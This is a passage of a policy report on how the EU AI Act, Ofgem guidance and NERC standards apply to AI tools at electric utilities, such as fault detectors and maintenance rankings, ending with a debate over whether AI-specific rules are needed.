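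Systems in the listed areas are not classed as high-risk if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. A supplier that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning. The table shows how these provisions apply to four tools.

| Tool | Likely classification | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault detector that triggers protection | High-risk | The detector only records events, and separate relays provide the protection |
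| Maintenance ranking | Uncertain, probably not high-risk if planners decide and inspections continue | The ranking replaces inspections that find dangerous defects |
| Incident report classifier | Probably not high-risk | The software closes reports of dangerous conditions without human review |
| Tool used only for cybersecurity | Not high-risk | The company also uses it to detect equipment faults |

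The detector that triggers protection is the clearest case. If it fails to open a breaker during a short circuit, equipment can burn and people can be hurt. The supplier could hardly call the detector's work a preparatory task, because nobody assesses the result before the breaker opens.

The maintenance ranking is the hardest to classify. A low rank may leave a dangerous cable in place, and its failure can endanger people. But the ranking does not directly protect anything, and a planner decides whether to act on it. CartoLine probably falls outside the category as long as Enedis's managers decide on each case and the company does not skip an inspection because there is no report.

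The Act's recitals give sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates as examples of narrow procedural tasks, and both are relevant to the report classifier. But software that decides no one will look further at a report does more than sort it, so a company that automates the handling of low-priority reports has a weaker claim to the exemption. Nuclear plants may also face separate national rules.

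A tool's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the supplier states in its instructions and sales material. If a utility uses the tool for a different purpose, such as using a ranking sold for planning as a safety system, it can become the "provider" under the Act and take on the supplier's duties. A utility that builds a high-risk tool for its own use is also a provider.

The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on classification, with practical examples. A company should check for the latest version of the guidelines before it classifies a tool. Guidelines can settle many borderline cases in practice, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

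### Duties for high-risk systems

A high-risk system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. Suppliers and users must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months of logs is enough to investigate the outage in the example, but checking calibration can take years of failure data. The requirement covers the system's own events, so a company has to add repair results from other records.

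**Human oversight.** The supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Under the Act, overseers must be aware of automation bias. The user must assign the work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a fast protection tool, oversight must consist mainly of limits approved in advance, testing and a way to switch it off.

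**Accuracy.** The Act requires a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose but sets no minimum percentage. The supplier must state that level in the instructions, along with the metrics used. A buyer should look for recall and the false-positive rate, because overall accuracy is misleading when faults are rare. Suppliers must also guard against feedback loops in systems that keep learning, such as a model that retrains on records influenced by its own alerts.

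**Incident reporting.** The supplier must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A user that discovers a serious incident must inform the supplier immediately. The five-hour outage would probably not count as irreversible disruption, but it could still be a serious incident if someone was badly hurt. The reporting duty is narrower for suppliers that already have equivalent duties under other EU law.

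These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes electricity supply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already in service when the rules begin to apply will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Utilities replace equipment slowly, so some older detectors could remain outside the rules for many years.

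### Great Britain and North America

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published voluntary guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025 rather than imposing new duties. The guidance describes good practice in governance, risk assessment and staff competence, intended to keep companies' use of AI safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. Ofgem asks companies to match their precautions to the risk of each use, and does not create a high-risk category. It also reminds them that their licences and the laws on safety, data protection and network security still apply.

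This approach avoids arguments about whether a maintenance ranking is a safety component. But a company that keeps no record of its low scores breaks no rule in the guidance, and Ofgem would have to show that the company had breached some other duty.

North America's mandatory reliability standards base their requirements on the condition of the grid, regardless of the software used to run it. Transmission operators must act to keep their area reliable whether advice comes from a person, a fixed rule or a neural network. They must also staff the control room with certified operators. When a breaker on the main grid opens, the owner of the protection system generally has 120 days to determine whether that system operated incorrectly. This requirement would also apply to a relay that uses a learned model. NERC also requires an alarm monitor in control rooms, regardless of how the alarm software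 works.

Other NERC standards cover part of the audit trail. Mondaq lists three that apply to AI connected with operational technology: CIP-005 on network boundaries, CIP-007 on system security, and CIP-010 on configuration changes. Under CIP-010, companies must record the software versions on important control systems and authorise and document changes to them. A new model file would probably count as a software change, but a new threshold might not if staff can alter it on a settings page. In the example, such a record could show the move to version 3.2 but omit the threshold's increase from 0.60 to 0.70.

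The requirements are also difficult to meet for models that change often or run with little human oversight, according to Mondaq. A model that retrains every night could generate 365 changes a year. A utility can avoid the problem by retraining outside the control system and releasing a tested version a few times a year.

NERC's standards generally cover the high-voltage grid, not local distribution. The table shows how each set of rules would apply if the alert had been missed in an area those rules cover.

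| Rules | Binding? | What brings a tool under them | Application to the missed alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for high-risk tools in electricity supply | Intended use as a safety component | Depends on whether the ranking replaces safety inspections |
| Ofgem's guidance | No | Use of AI in the energy sector | Good practice applies, along with existing licence duties |
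| NERC standards | Yes | Effect on the high-voltage grid | Probably none, because the circuit is local |
| New York order | Yes, as a duty to report | The order's definition of an AI system | The tool belongs in the inventory, but the published accounts mention no duty to list the miss |

### Do utilities need rules specific to AI?

Utilities already have duties to keep the grid reliable, and regulators can penalise them when they fail. Supporters of relying on these duties can point out that an outage affects customers the same way whether a neural network or a badly set relay caused it. A rule that applies only to AI would also encourage companies to argue that their software is not AI. Under the EU AI Act, software that follows only rules written by people is not AI, so a company could escape the Act's duties by replacing a well-tested model with a crude fixed limit that misses more faults.

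More rules can also add paperwork without improving safety. Debes warned Help Net Security that the EU Act could lead to "compliance theater". Sean Burri, an engineer at Dominion Energy, wrote in a personal capacity in Utility Dive that differing regional regulations in the United States hinder adoption by utilities. If each state defines AI differently, a company with customers in five states may have to keep five inventories of the same tools. Burri recommends clearer and more unified policy.

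The argument for AI-specific rules is that existing duties leave gaps. Reliability penalties usually follow a failure, but a detector can get worse for months before anyone loses power. A learned model can also behave differently because its data have changed, and a configuration standard won't catch this if the software is the same. NERC's standards also bind only utilities and grid operators, not the companies that sell them models.

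That last gap becomes more serious as more utilities buy the same products. If 30 utilities install one supplier's update and it leaves out meters that report late, each may record a few unexplained outages that seem to be chance. Only someone who can compare their reports will see the common cause. An inventory that names suppliers and versions would help, as would a duty on suppliers to report serious faults. A utility's duty to its own customers does not address this problem, and neither does a penalty after one large failure.

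*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities* (Slate, Parisot and colleagues, 2024) calls for regulators, policymakers and utilities to develop a shared understanding of such problems, because AI's benefits for clean energy must be weighed against risks to privacy, security and trust. People who favour existing duties and people who favour new rules disagree less than it seems. Few in the first group would object to a utility keeping the records it needs to explain an outage, and the EU AI Act leaves most uses of AI outside its high-risk category.

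The gaps justify a duty to keep decision records and report faults in shared products, but this duty should depend on the consequences of failure, not the type of algorithm. It would then cover the 270-volt disconnection rule as well as a learned fault detector, but not an assistant that drafts e-mails. It would also remove the incentive to replace a good model with a poor rule. The burden would be greatest for small utilities, which have few people to maintain the records, so regulators would need to accept simple logs for simple tools.

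Nobody has yet shown that utilities under AI-specific regulations have fewer or shorter outages than others. New York's six-monthly reports could begin to provide evidence if the commission asks which incidents learned detectors and older fixed-rule tools missed, and why. If both fail for the same reasons, the argument for regulating learned detectors separately will be much weaker.
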